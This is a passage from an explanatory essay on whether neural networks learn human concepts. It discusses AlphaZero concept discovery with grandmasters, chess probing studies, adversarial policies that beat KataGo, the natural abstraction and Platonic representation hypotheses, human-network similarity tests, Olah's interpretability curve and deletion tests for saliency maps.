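The search produced many directions, including some that applied to only one position and some that represented ideas players already had. Schut and colleagues used two filters to choose among them.

The first stage tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions by imitating the final version's move probabilities, and was then tested on the rest. For comparison, the same student was also trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the reported examples, students learned the concept much faster from positions that illustrated it than from random ones. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

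The second filter compared human games with AlphaZero's. They ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and found the main directions in each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild each candidate from k directions of either kind:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

If the error were 0.6 with directions from human games and 0.5 with directions from AlphaZero's, the novelty would be 0.1. The researchers kept a candidate only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried. This second filter removed 27.1% of the candidates that had passed the first. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

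Schut and colleagues also compared AlphaZero's games as a whole with human games, using 17,184 positions from each. They measured the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, although the boards themselves were about equally varied (728 and 730). The activations from AlphaZero's games therefore vary in at least 412 independent directions that those from this sample of human games do not.

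That hints at something new, but it does not measure what people know, because both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network and nobody recorded what human players were thinking. A grandmaster might fully understand an idea that rarely comes up in human games. A larger sample of human games might also contain some of the missing directions. Rank counts a direction however little the activations vary along it, so some of the 412 may matter very little to the network. Similarly, the novelty score measures how unusual a direction is in human games, not how unfamiliar it is to human players.

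### Four grandmasters

Four leading grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, then tried to learn the concepts that remained. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. First they chose moves in one set of positions. Next they saw the same positions with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. Finally they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

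Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles over the three stages, which is consistent with 12 puzzles per stage for three grandmasters and 16 for the fourth. The last column of the table converts the percentages using these counts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
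| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

All four players improved, one of them by a single puzzle, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. That is more than luck would usually produce if all the puzzles were equally hard. But Schut and colleagues say that the puzzles varied in difficulty and quality, and the final set differed from the first. With so few puzzles per person, a slightly easier final set could account for much of the gain.

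A more serious problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group in their study of grandmasters. The grandmasters may have learned the particular concepts, or they may have guessed AlphaZero's moves better because they learned something more general about its style, such as that its play gives less weight to keeping extra pieces than people do. A second group could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games and then taken the same final test. Schut and colleagues made this comparison for the student networks but do not report one for the grandmasters.

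The scoring may also have missed some of what the grandmasters learned. They often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final comments and then chose another, which counted as a wrong answer.

### New ideas made from old ones

The grandmasters' comments are as informative as their scores. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3. The pawn on h6 weakens the protection of Black's king, so the detour is useful even though it looks like a wasted move. In one continuation, it lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, a sacrifice that loses without the pawn on h6.

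The grandmaster called AlphaZero's idea "clever" and explained it in ordinary chess terms. Provoking a pawn weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar plans, although sacrificing a queen for a long-term advantage is rare. On the four puzzles for this concept at the first stage, the grandmaster never found AlphaZero's move, but found it in two of four at the last stage.

Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected it in a later one, and Schut and colleagues conclude that the player probably had not learned the concept. They suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it treats a concept as relevant and how much weight the concept gets. Unlike people, AlphaZero never learned rules of thumb such as getting the king to safety early. People also simplify a winning position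 to save time and reduce the risk of a mistake, but AlphaZero's training did not reward finishing quickly.

If that is right, these concepts are less foreign than Schut and colleagues' phrase "super-human knowledge" might suggest. People already had names for the parts but lacked the combination or a sense of when to use it. A list of human concepts would still have missed the new ones, because separate probes for "space" and "king safety" would not reveal a plan that trades one for the other.

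### What the filters removed

The study shows that people can probably learn some of the concepts that AlphaZero has learned and they haven't. It cannot show what share of those concepts people could learn, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that had already passed a test of teachability.

Nobody knows what the rejected 97.6% contained. Many of the directions were probably accidents of the method or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to how they chose the student, so it does not measure how many concepts were unlearnable. But the filter would also have rejected any concept that the network uses and that is very hard to teach. It tests whether a network with the same design as the teacher can learn a concept, and some concepts may be easy for such a network but impossible for people, or the reverse.

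Filtering was a sensible choice for a study that had so little of the grandmasters' time. To learn about the limits of human understanding, though, researchers would have to include some concepts that failed the filter but clearly affected AlphaZero's moves. If people failed to learn these concepts after several kinds of teaching, that would be some evidence that the concepts are beyond human understanding.

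### Human concepts that fade in later layers

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) offer more direct support for the idea that strong networks work in unfamiliar ways. They studied a model with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without search, and trained probes for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (well-protected squares in enemy territory), at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the model's 18.

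In layers 2 and 5, a linear probe identified the concepts with 70% to 85% accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. Guessing between two equally common answers would give 50%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers "drift toward alien representations" as the network optimises for winning.

The fall seems real, since they found it with three kinds of probe, but it has other possible explanations. The network's last layers have to evaluate a move, and once the network has used control of the centre to do that, it may no longer need to represent it separately. McGrath and colleagues saw the same pattern in AlphaZero, where probes for threats were most accurate in an early layer and then became much worse. They suggested that later layers either discard the information or store it in a nonlinear form that the probe cannot detect.

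Lomasov and colleagues also tried a more flexible probe, which could in principle detect a concept encoded nonlinearly, and it did worse than the linear ones. But its input was 79 tokens of 1,024 activations each, or about 81,000 numbers per position, and the puzzle collection they used has only about 100 positions for each concept, so the probe could easily miss a concept that was there.

The later layers might also hold a related concept that the probe misses, just as linear probes for black and white discs missed the Othello model's representation of discs as "mine" and "yours". That would fit the "alien" reading better, although "mine" and "yours" turned out to be easy to understand.

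High probe accuracy in the early layers is also weaker evidence of human-like thinking than it seems. Layer 2 is still close to the raw board, so a probe may be computing the concept from the positions of the pieces even if the network hasn't. In that case, the network's representation changes from a description of the board, which a probe can use to compute many concepts, to a judgement about a move, which contains less of that information. Lower accuracy in later layers would then reflect this change rather than a shift from human to alien thinking.

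Lomasov and colleagues' second experiment used Chess960, a variant in which the back-row pieces start in a random order. Probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on Chess960 positions. For knight outposts, for example, accuracy with the best method fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. Lomasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model memorised patterns instead of understanding the concepts. The model also plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess, which supports their interpretation. But the probes were trained only on ordinary chess too, which may explain part of the drop. A probe trained and tested only on Chess960 did no better on knight outposts, at 72.5%, which counts against that explanation, although it was trained on only 40 examples of each concept.

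A probe that stops working shows only that one description no longer fits. To establish that the model now uses an alien representation instead, researchers would have to find that representation and show that changing it changes the model's moves.

### Newer work on chess networks

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines Leela Chess Zero without starting from a list of concepts. It uses relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate each part of the network with a dictionary of latents. This makes it possible to trace how latents in one layer affect later latents and the final move.

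In one position, White could give checkmate immediately, but Leela gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a different check. Lin and colleagues traced this error to latents that gave too much weight to defensive duties connected with the pawn on g2, and supported this diagnosis by changing the latents and observing the effect. Here a strong network made a mistake that people can understand in chess terms.

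Selecting latents still depended on human judgement. Three chess players rated how consistent the latents seemed, giving those for one part of the network an average of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 2.05 for single units. Lin and colleagues also wrote exact rules for some of the latents they could interpret, and measured precision (how often the rule holds when the latent is active) and recall (how often the latent is active when the rule holds).

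A latent for the opponent's knight scored 100% on both precision and recall. Another, labelled "squares with the same colour as OwnKing", had 100% precision but only 8.6% recall. The label is true of every square where the latent is active, but it also fits half the board, so it leaves out most of what determines when the latent is active. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to several latents sharing one concept. The latent might instead follow a narrower rule that nobody has worked out.

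Some unexpected findings about chess networks are easy to understand. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* mentions a study that found an attention head in Maia-3, a small chess model, with a distinctive role in suppressing "aimless" knight moves. Few people would have thought to test for this, but any player can see why it is useful.

### Explanations chosen by how well they predict

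Another approach drops the requirement that people recognise a concept. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models to write "motifs", small programs that return true or false for a position. Their method keeps a motif if it is true at least slightly more often in winning positions than in losing ones (a gap of more than one percentage point) and does not overlap too much with a better motif. To explain a good move, the method picks the motifs that best distinguish the positions that follow it from those that follow a worse move.

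Many of the motifs are familiar, such as being ahead in material or having both bishops, but others are odd. One counts material only in the central block of squares from c3 to f6. Another is true when the opponent's share of legal moves that risk losing the moved piece is at least 12 percentage points higher than the player's. People can follow these rules, but players have no names for them, and a reviewer who judged motifs by familiarity might well have rejected them.

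Press and Golubev tested the motifs on 24 new positions for each move. Eight followed the good move and kept its advantage, eight followed the worse move, and eight followed the good move but then lost the advantage through a later mistake. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy on the three groups. A motif based on an accidental difference, such as a pawn on a certain square, scores low because that difference remains after the advantage has gone. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 0.031 on average when asked directly for motifs and 0.296 with the new method, the best result of the eight models.

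That is a large improvement, but the score is still low. Answering at random for each position would average about 0.35. Real motifs tend to produce the same answer for similar positions, so they often score either very well or zero. The typical explanation was therefore unreliable, although some were good. Fifteen titled players preferred the new explanations to the direct ones in 59.9% of 232 comparisons, but the margin of error includes 50%.

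The method also provides limited evidence about what networks compute. Press and Golubev say their score measures how well a motif distinguishes good positions from bad ones, not whether it matches the engine's internal reasoning. An engine might reach the same evaluation through different reasoning. However, the method does show how to accept an unfamiliar rule based on its predictions.

### Beating a superhuman program with bad Go

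Research on Go has found a different kind of gap between people and networks. In Go, players take turns placing stones, and capture a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. Much of the skill is judging which groups are safe from capture.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained an adversary through repeated games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's own moves as training data. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

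The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second adversary, trained against the corrected program with about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training, gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won all 1,048 games against the corrected program when that program played without search. It also won 97.3% of games against the original version playing with enough search to be far stronger than any person. Even when KataGo used 10 million search steps per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

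The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. Against the adversary, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before KataGo lost the ring.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. People can easily learn the strategy too. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the adversary's games and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before the adversary did.

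### Defences that failed

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the new version.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's training on ring positions, which had continued into 2024. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat the adversary. The third replaced the convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, with a vision transformer. The table gives the adversary's win rate against each defence and the amount of search the Go program used.

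| Go program | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, undefended | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
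| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The rates are not directly comparable, because each adversary was trained differently, but they do show that the defences did not generalise, since every one failed against a new attack. The defences still made new attacks need more computation and win less often, and the programs became very good at beating adversaries they had already faced. To a person, the rings in the later attacks differ only slightly from the original ones and are just as easy to handle.

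Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version with 512 search steps, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

### A good substitute for a human concept

According to Tseng and colleagues, the programs fail to represent ring-shaped groups, a feature that amateurs learn easily. Of Kim's two circles, only the human one contains this feature, so the failure by itself is not evidence that the programs have a non-human feature. But the programs must use something to judge whether a group is safe, and it works well enough to beat professionals.

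Nobody has fully described what they use instead. KataGo's developer suggested that the convolutional network had learned a local method for judging safety that examines a group piece by piece and fails on large rings. The vision transformer's defeat shows that the convolutional design is not the only cause, and Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is that these programs train only against copies of themselves. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations for two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed a ring in one of them. The activations were similar up to layer 25 and differed sharply in a few channels at layer 26. Training on ring positions changed those channels in a similar way, so they are a good place to look for an explanation.

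A researcher could reasonably mistake the substitute for the human concept. In ordinary games, KataGo's assessment of which groups are safe must almost always match an expert's, or it would not win, so a probe for "safe group" trained on those games could be very accurate. The substitute and the human concept would differ only on ring-shaped groups, which hardly ever occur unless an opponent sets out to create them.

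## Whether more capable networks come to share human concepts

KataGo can beat professionals without the human idea of a safe group. That may be a flaw of narrow training that broader and more capable networks would not have. If such networks generally come to use human concepts, researchers who favour familiar explanations will rarely miss much. But if a network can do just as well with other concepts, these researchers could miss more as AI improves.

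### Why the world might favour certain concepts

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, some concepts are useful to any kind of mind because of how the world works. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides the hypothesis into three claims.

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it.
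- Human compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: many kinds of mind, natural or artificial, learn roughly the same summaries.

Suppose perfectly elastic balls bounce around in a sealed box. Any small uncertainty about their positions grows until nobody can predict where a given ball will be, but the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same. Those three numbers are the only lasting information about the system. Similarly, a gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but only its angle matters to the rest of the gearbox. Any network that had to predict how the gearbox moves would benefit from representing that angle.

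Mathematically, summaries of two distant systems are good if the systems' details become statistically independent once the summaries are known. The summaries then capture everything that connects the systems. In 2021 there was no practical way to calculate such summaries for realistic systems. Wentworth planned to build a tool to do this, an "abstraction thermometer", and eventually apply it to the real world to see whether it returned things people recognise.

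Of the three claims, only human compatibility would make the bias harmless, and it could be false even if abstractability and convergence are true. Energy is an excellent summary of a gas, but people managed fires for thousands of years before physicists had a precise concept of it. A network might find the next such summary before people do, and its concept would then be unfamiliar to them. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* adds that if reality is very unlike the everyday picture of it, learning to model it better will lead a network away from human concepts.

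### Pictures and captions of the same world

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It suggests three reasons: the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations work for all of them; larger networks are more likely to find the best representation; and training favours simple solutions.

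They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together. With enough data, the similarity that such a network assigns to the pair approaches, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))]

Suppose rain and umbrellas each occur in 10% of moments, and occur together in 5%. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in only 1%. The ratio of the actual frequency to the expected one is 5, and its natural logarithm is about 1.6. If every event had exactly one picture and one sentence, these frequencies would be the same in pictures and text, so networks trained on either would learn the same similarities.

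Real pictures and sentences don't convey exactly the same information. Huh and colleagues point out that an image can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may not capture the experience of a total solar eclipse. They therefore measured how similar real networks are, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia.

1. For each picture, find the ten other pictures with the most similar activations in a vision model.
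2. For its caption, find the ten other captions with the most similar activations in a language model.
3. Count how many of the ten pictures belong to the same pairs as the ten captions, and divide by ten.
4. Average over all the pictures.

Better language models aligned more closely with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, on a scale where unrelated models would score about 0.01 and perfectly matched ones 1. At 0.16, a picture and its caption shared fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

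### How much of the agreement survives

Part of the apparent trend was an artefact. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that wider networks can score higher on some measures even when their activations are unrelated. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, which can raise the score because researchers usually report the best match. To correct for both effects, they repeatedly shuffled the captions, recalculated the best match each time, and counted only similarity above what shuffling usually produced. This lowered the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure of overall layout, but left it near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. They conclude that networks are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

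In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that this conclusion is too narrow. For each model, they connected all the items with the set of links that had the smallest total length, then checked which links two models shared. This method describes the whole collection, not just small neighbourhoods. Agreement still generally rose with model size after the same correction, but it weakened when the shared links also had to be of similar length. This suggests that networks converge much more on which things are related than on how closely they are related.

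The size of the collection matters even more. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the nearest-neighbour test with a vision model and a language model, and the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. A small collection may contain only one other car, so that car is the nearest neighbour in both models. In a huge collection, the nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model. Two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the harder test doesn't explain the whole fall.

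When Koepke and colleagues let the neighbourhood grow in proportion to the collection, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions narrowed the gap between them, but the improvement levelled off by 100 to 250 words. The link between ability and agreement also weakened, as recent language models that did better on reasoning tests resembled vision models less than the earlier trend predicted.

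All these studies compare networks with other networks, so even perfect agreement would not show that humans share the same features. Separately trained image classifiers, for example, share non-robust features that people barely notice.

### Comparing networks with people

Researchers compare people and networks directly by giving both the same task. In the odd-one-out task, they show three objects, such as a dog, a cat and a hammer, and ask which is least like the other two. From millions of choices, they can work out a set of dimensions, such as "animal-related" or "round", that predicts the answers.

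In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) analyzed 4.7 million judgments that models made about 1,854 natural objects. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. The judgments yielded 66 dimensions that people could interpret and that matched patterns of activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. Du and colleagues describe the models' representations as similar to human ones in fundamental ways, but not identical.

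This is evidence of real overlap, but the method favours readable results. It looks for a small number of dimensions that never take negative values, so one dimension can't cancel another. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) use a related method in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* and say that these constraints help people interpret the dimensions. The objects were also ones people already had names for.

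The overlap is weaker for concepts tied to the senses. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used concepts from the language model LLaMA3-70B to predict human odd-one-out choices. The predictions were less accurate than the agreement between people would allow, and the model diverged from people on visual dimensions. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reached the conclusion in its title by comparing human and model ratings of about 4,442 words.

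Mahner and colleagues show how a familiar label can hide a difference between a network's dimension and a human one. They collected 20 million odd-one-out choices from VGG-16, an older image classifier, and extracted 70 dimensions, compared with 68 from human choices. Many of the network's dimensions looked familiar to people, and the usual checks supported their labels. Heat maps highlighted the expected parts of the picture, and images generated to maximise a dimension fitted its label. Changing an object's colour, shape or background mostly had the predicted effect.

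They then compared each dimension with its closest human counterpart. The network's "animal" dimension was very low for some animals and high for things such as cages and mesh, though the usual checks alone would have supported the label. Its "string" dimension included objects that were not like string. The network often chose the same odd one out as people but relied on different dimensions, with more weight on appearance and less on meaning.

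Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found in *Human alignment of neural network representations* that the size and design of image networks had essentially no effect on how well they matched human judgments. The training data and the training task mattered much more. This suggests that greater ability alone does not bring networks closer to people. Reweighting and combining the networks' activations to fit one set of human judgments also improved the match on two other sets, which suggests that the networks held much of the relevant information but weighted it differently from people. The study covered only image networks from 2022 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current systems.

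A similar prediction applies to brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if models and brains both approach the same representation of reality, larger and more competent models should resemble brains more closely. Du and colleagues' study doesn't test this prediction because it shows similarity to the brain at only one level of ability.

### Several routes past human ability

A network could go from below human ability to above it without ever using human concepts, because useful concepts can differ in many ways at once. People sometimes argue for convergence as if concepts lay along a single line, from crude ones through human ones to better ones, so that an improving network would have to pass through the human concepts.

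Human navigation provides some evidence that success at the same task doesn't require the same concepts. Traditional navigators in the Pacific kept track of a voyage by imagining a third island, separate from their origin and destination, and following its apparent movement against the stars. Sailors who used charts pictured the voyage from above. Both methods worked, but each group found the other's hard to understand, even though they had the same kind of brain and were crossing the same kind of sea.

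A small calculation shows that the choice of concepts can be arbitrary even when the information is identical. Suppose people describe objects by two independent quantities, u and v, each with a variance of 1. A network uses

p = (u + v)/√2 and q = (u − v)/√2

The network can predict anything from p and q as well as people can predict it from u and v. But p and q each have a correlation of only 0.71 with u, so neither is the human concept. Going from u and v to p and q is a rotation, which preserves the distance between any two objects, so the nearest-neighbour score would be a perfect 1. Bau and colleagues saw this problem in a real image classifier when they rotated its units and lost most of the matches with human concepts.

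This example is mild because a researcher who thought of u could still recover it by adding p and q. The network could also keep and discard different information than humans do, and then no recombination would recover the human concept.

Defenders of natural abstractions reply that the world limits which concepts a network is likely to learn. Trees are such a regular pattern that almost any observer on Earth would notice them. The reply is less convincing for concepts such as betrayal, which depend on how people think. Learning those concepts would help a system that deals with people or learns from their writing, but not one that designs proteins.

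### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, has proposed that as networks become more capable, their concepts become more human and later less so. A curve of how easy models are to interpret against how capable they are illustrates the idea. Hubinger (2019) describes it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, based on conversations with Olah, and warns that the account is an interpretation.

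Very simple models are easy to interpret. In a linear regression, for example, each input has a single coefficient. Somewhat stronger models are harder to interpret because they still lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, and rely on confused approximations. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer and more recognisable. Beyond human ability, the concepts stay clear but become increasingly alien, so the models become harder to interpret again.

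The curve is a conjecture, and some parts of it have better evidence than others. The initial fall is hardly disputed, because an early image classifier is harder to interpret than a regression with five coefficients.

The evidence that networks become easier to interpret as they become more capable is mixed. Hubinger's one example is that the image classifier InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the less capable AlexNet, but the two also differ in design, so the comparison can't show that capability is the reason. The readable latents in Claude 3 Sonnet fit the pattern, but that model learned from human writing, and autoencoders also find readable latents in networks with random weights. Muttenthaler and colleagues' result counts against a general link between size and human-like concepts, although matching human judgments is not quite the same as being readable.

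The final fall in the curve has the least evidence. AlphaZero plays far better than people, but the ideas grandmasters studied from it were mostly new combinations of familiar ones. Probes for human chess concepts become less accurate in the later layers of a strong network, but the curve describes differences between weaker and stronger networks, not between layers of one network.

The curve also treats ability as a single quantity. KataGo is superhuman in ordinary games but worse than an amateur at judging large rings, so it has no obvious place on the horizontal axis. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* partly avoids this problem by considering different kinds of concept separately. It predicts no final fall for perceptual concepts such as "dog", because the features people use to recognise dogs may be the best ones available. It says alien concepts are likely in theoretical physics, mathematics,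 and specialised activities that people have not yet conceptualised.

The division is sensible, but the prediction about perception looks too confident, since image classifiers already recognise familiar categories partly from non-robust features.

### What a similarity score can hide

A similarity score combines many dimensions into one number. Suppose a person and a network each represent objects with 66 independent dimensions, all centred on zero and equally variable. They share 63 of the dimensions, and the other three are unrelated. For each pair of objects, multiply their values on each dimension and add up the products to get a similarity. The correlation between the person's similarities and the network's is then

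63 / 66 ≈ 0.95

A network could get that score, which most researchers would call excellent agreement, and still decide whether to approve a loan using only its three private dimensions. Researchers could then learn nothing about the decision from the 63 shared ones. The score is even less informative if the private dimensions vary less. With a tenth of the variance, each adds a hundredth as much to the variation in similarity, and the correlation rises above 0.999, but the network could still amplify those small differences in a later layer and base its answer on them.

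Real scores have the same weakness. In Koepke and colleagues' tests on ImageNet photographs, three directions carried 80% of the weight in one common measure of similarity. By another measure, vision and language models had an agreement score of 0.75 on those three directions alone and 0.55 when all the others were included. Models of the same kind agreed about the extra directions, so these were not just noise. Mahner and colleagues found an overall correlation of 0.55 between people and VGG-16, but that single figure could not have shown that the "animal" dimension responded to cages.

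The choice of test items also affects measured convergence. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) notes that researchers had established convergence over groups of items, and shows that selecting particular images can raise or lower agreement between vision and language models. Most standard collections contain photographs that somebody chose to take or objects that somebody could name, so a feature that distinguishes situations people never photograph or name would have little chance to affect the score.

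Huh and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers often aim for systems that reason like people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Models trained on photographs and text produced by people may therefore share human concepts because of that data, rather than because only one good set of concepts is possible.

### Tests that could separate the views

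Researchers could test Wentworth's three claims by training networks of several designs, for several purposes, on data that people had hardly selected, such as continuous sensor recordings. They would then identify the features that most affect each network's output. If these were mostly human concepts, the result would strongly support all three claims. If the networks shared features that were mostly not human concepts, the claim of convergence would be right and the claim of human compatibility wrong. A preference for familiar explanations would then hide the same features in every network. If equally capable networks relied on different features, the result would favour the view that many sets of concepts are useful.

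Testing Olah's curve requires a series of networks that differ mainly in ability, such as saved versions of a chess program from its first games to superhuman play. McGrath and colleagues already probed AlphaZero at many stages of training, but the test would also have to measure how much of each version's choice of moves human concepts could explain. The curve predicts that this share will rise until the program plays about as well as the best people and then fall. If the share kept rising, that would favour natural abstractions.

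A fall in the explained share could also mean that the list of human concepts was too short. Researchers could check by having strong players study the unexplained moves and add any ideas they learned to the list. If the share recovered, the program's concepts were unfamiliar but learnable. A share that stayed low would support the final fall in Olah's curve.

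## Judging an explanation without asking whether people recognise it

If a network relies on concepts people lack, an accurate explanation of it will look strange, and so will many wrong ones. Researchers can try to tell accurate explanations from wrong ones without asking whether anyone recognises them. They can remove or alter the parts an explanation names and measure how the output changes. They can test an explanation method on a network whose mechanism they already know. Or they can compare how long descriptions have to be to predict the network accurately. Human preferences can still influence all of these tests.

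### Removing what a heat map highlights

The deletion test starts with a photograph and a heat map. A researcher removes pixels in order, beginning with those the map marks as most important, and records the network's probability for the class. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* also describes the reverse, an insertion test that restores the pixels in the same order. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) defines the deletion score as an area under a curve:

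deletion score = ∫₀¹ p(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is the probability after removing a fraction θ of the image. A lower score is better, because the probability should fall quickly if the most important pixels are removed first.

A researcher could examine the earlier classifier, which recognises boats mainly by the water around them, by dividing a photograph into four equal regions and covering them with grey one at a time.

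| Share covered | Map A (water, hull, shore, sky) | Map B (hull, shore, water, sky) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 75% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives areas of 0.275 for map A and 0.525 for map B. Map A scores better on this measure, although map B would have scored better in the pointing game.

The grey paint can distort this result. Suppose the classifier was trained on many pictures of cars on grey roads, so a grey block in the middle of a picture makes "car" more likely. Covering the hull might then cut the probability of "boat" to 0.2 immediately, and covering the shore might leave it there. Map B's score improves to 0.25 and beats map A's, although the classifier still depends mainly on water when classifying real photographs.

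*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one remedy, remove and retrain, in which researchers remove the pixels an explanation marks as important from every image, train a new network on the altered images, and compare its accuracy with that of a network trained after random removal. Because the new network was trained on images with gaps, their strangeness no longer explains a drop in accuracy. But every point on the accuracy curve requires another round of training, and the test measures what a new network can learn rather than what the original one used.

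This difference matters when the data contain the same information twice. If a film review includes both "superb" and "excellent", a new network can learn from one after researchers remove the other. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) reduces this problem by recalculating which words are important after each round of removal. The shape of the gaps can also reveal the answer, since a lake-shaped hole in a picture suggests that it showed a boat. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) credits this finding to an earlier test called ROAD, which fills the gaps with estimated content instead of retraining the network.

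A test that doesn't rely on human judgement can still favour smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the retraining test on CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients and Guided Backprop, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Two methods with smooth maps did best, and the paper's own method matched them once its maps were smoothed. A likely reason is that a network can guess a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours but cannot guess a large missing patch. If so, the test penalises maps that accurately show fine detail, where many non-robust features lie.

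Rankings can also change with the order of removal. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), some methods score well when the most important pixels are removed first but badly when the least important are removed first. Removal tests are therefore more useful for identifying maps that do no better than chance than for choosing between good ones.

### Altering activations

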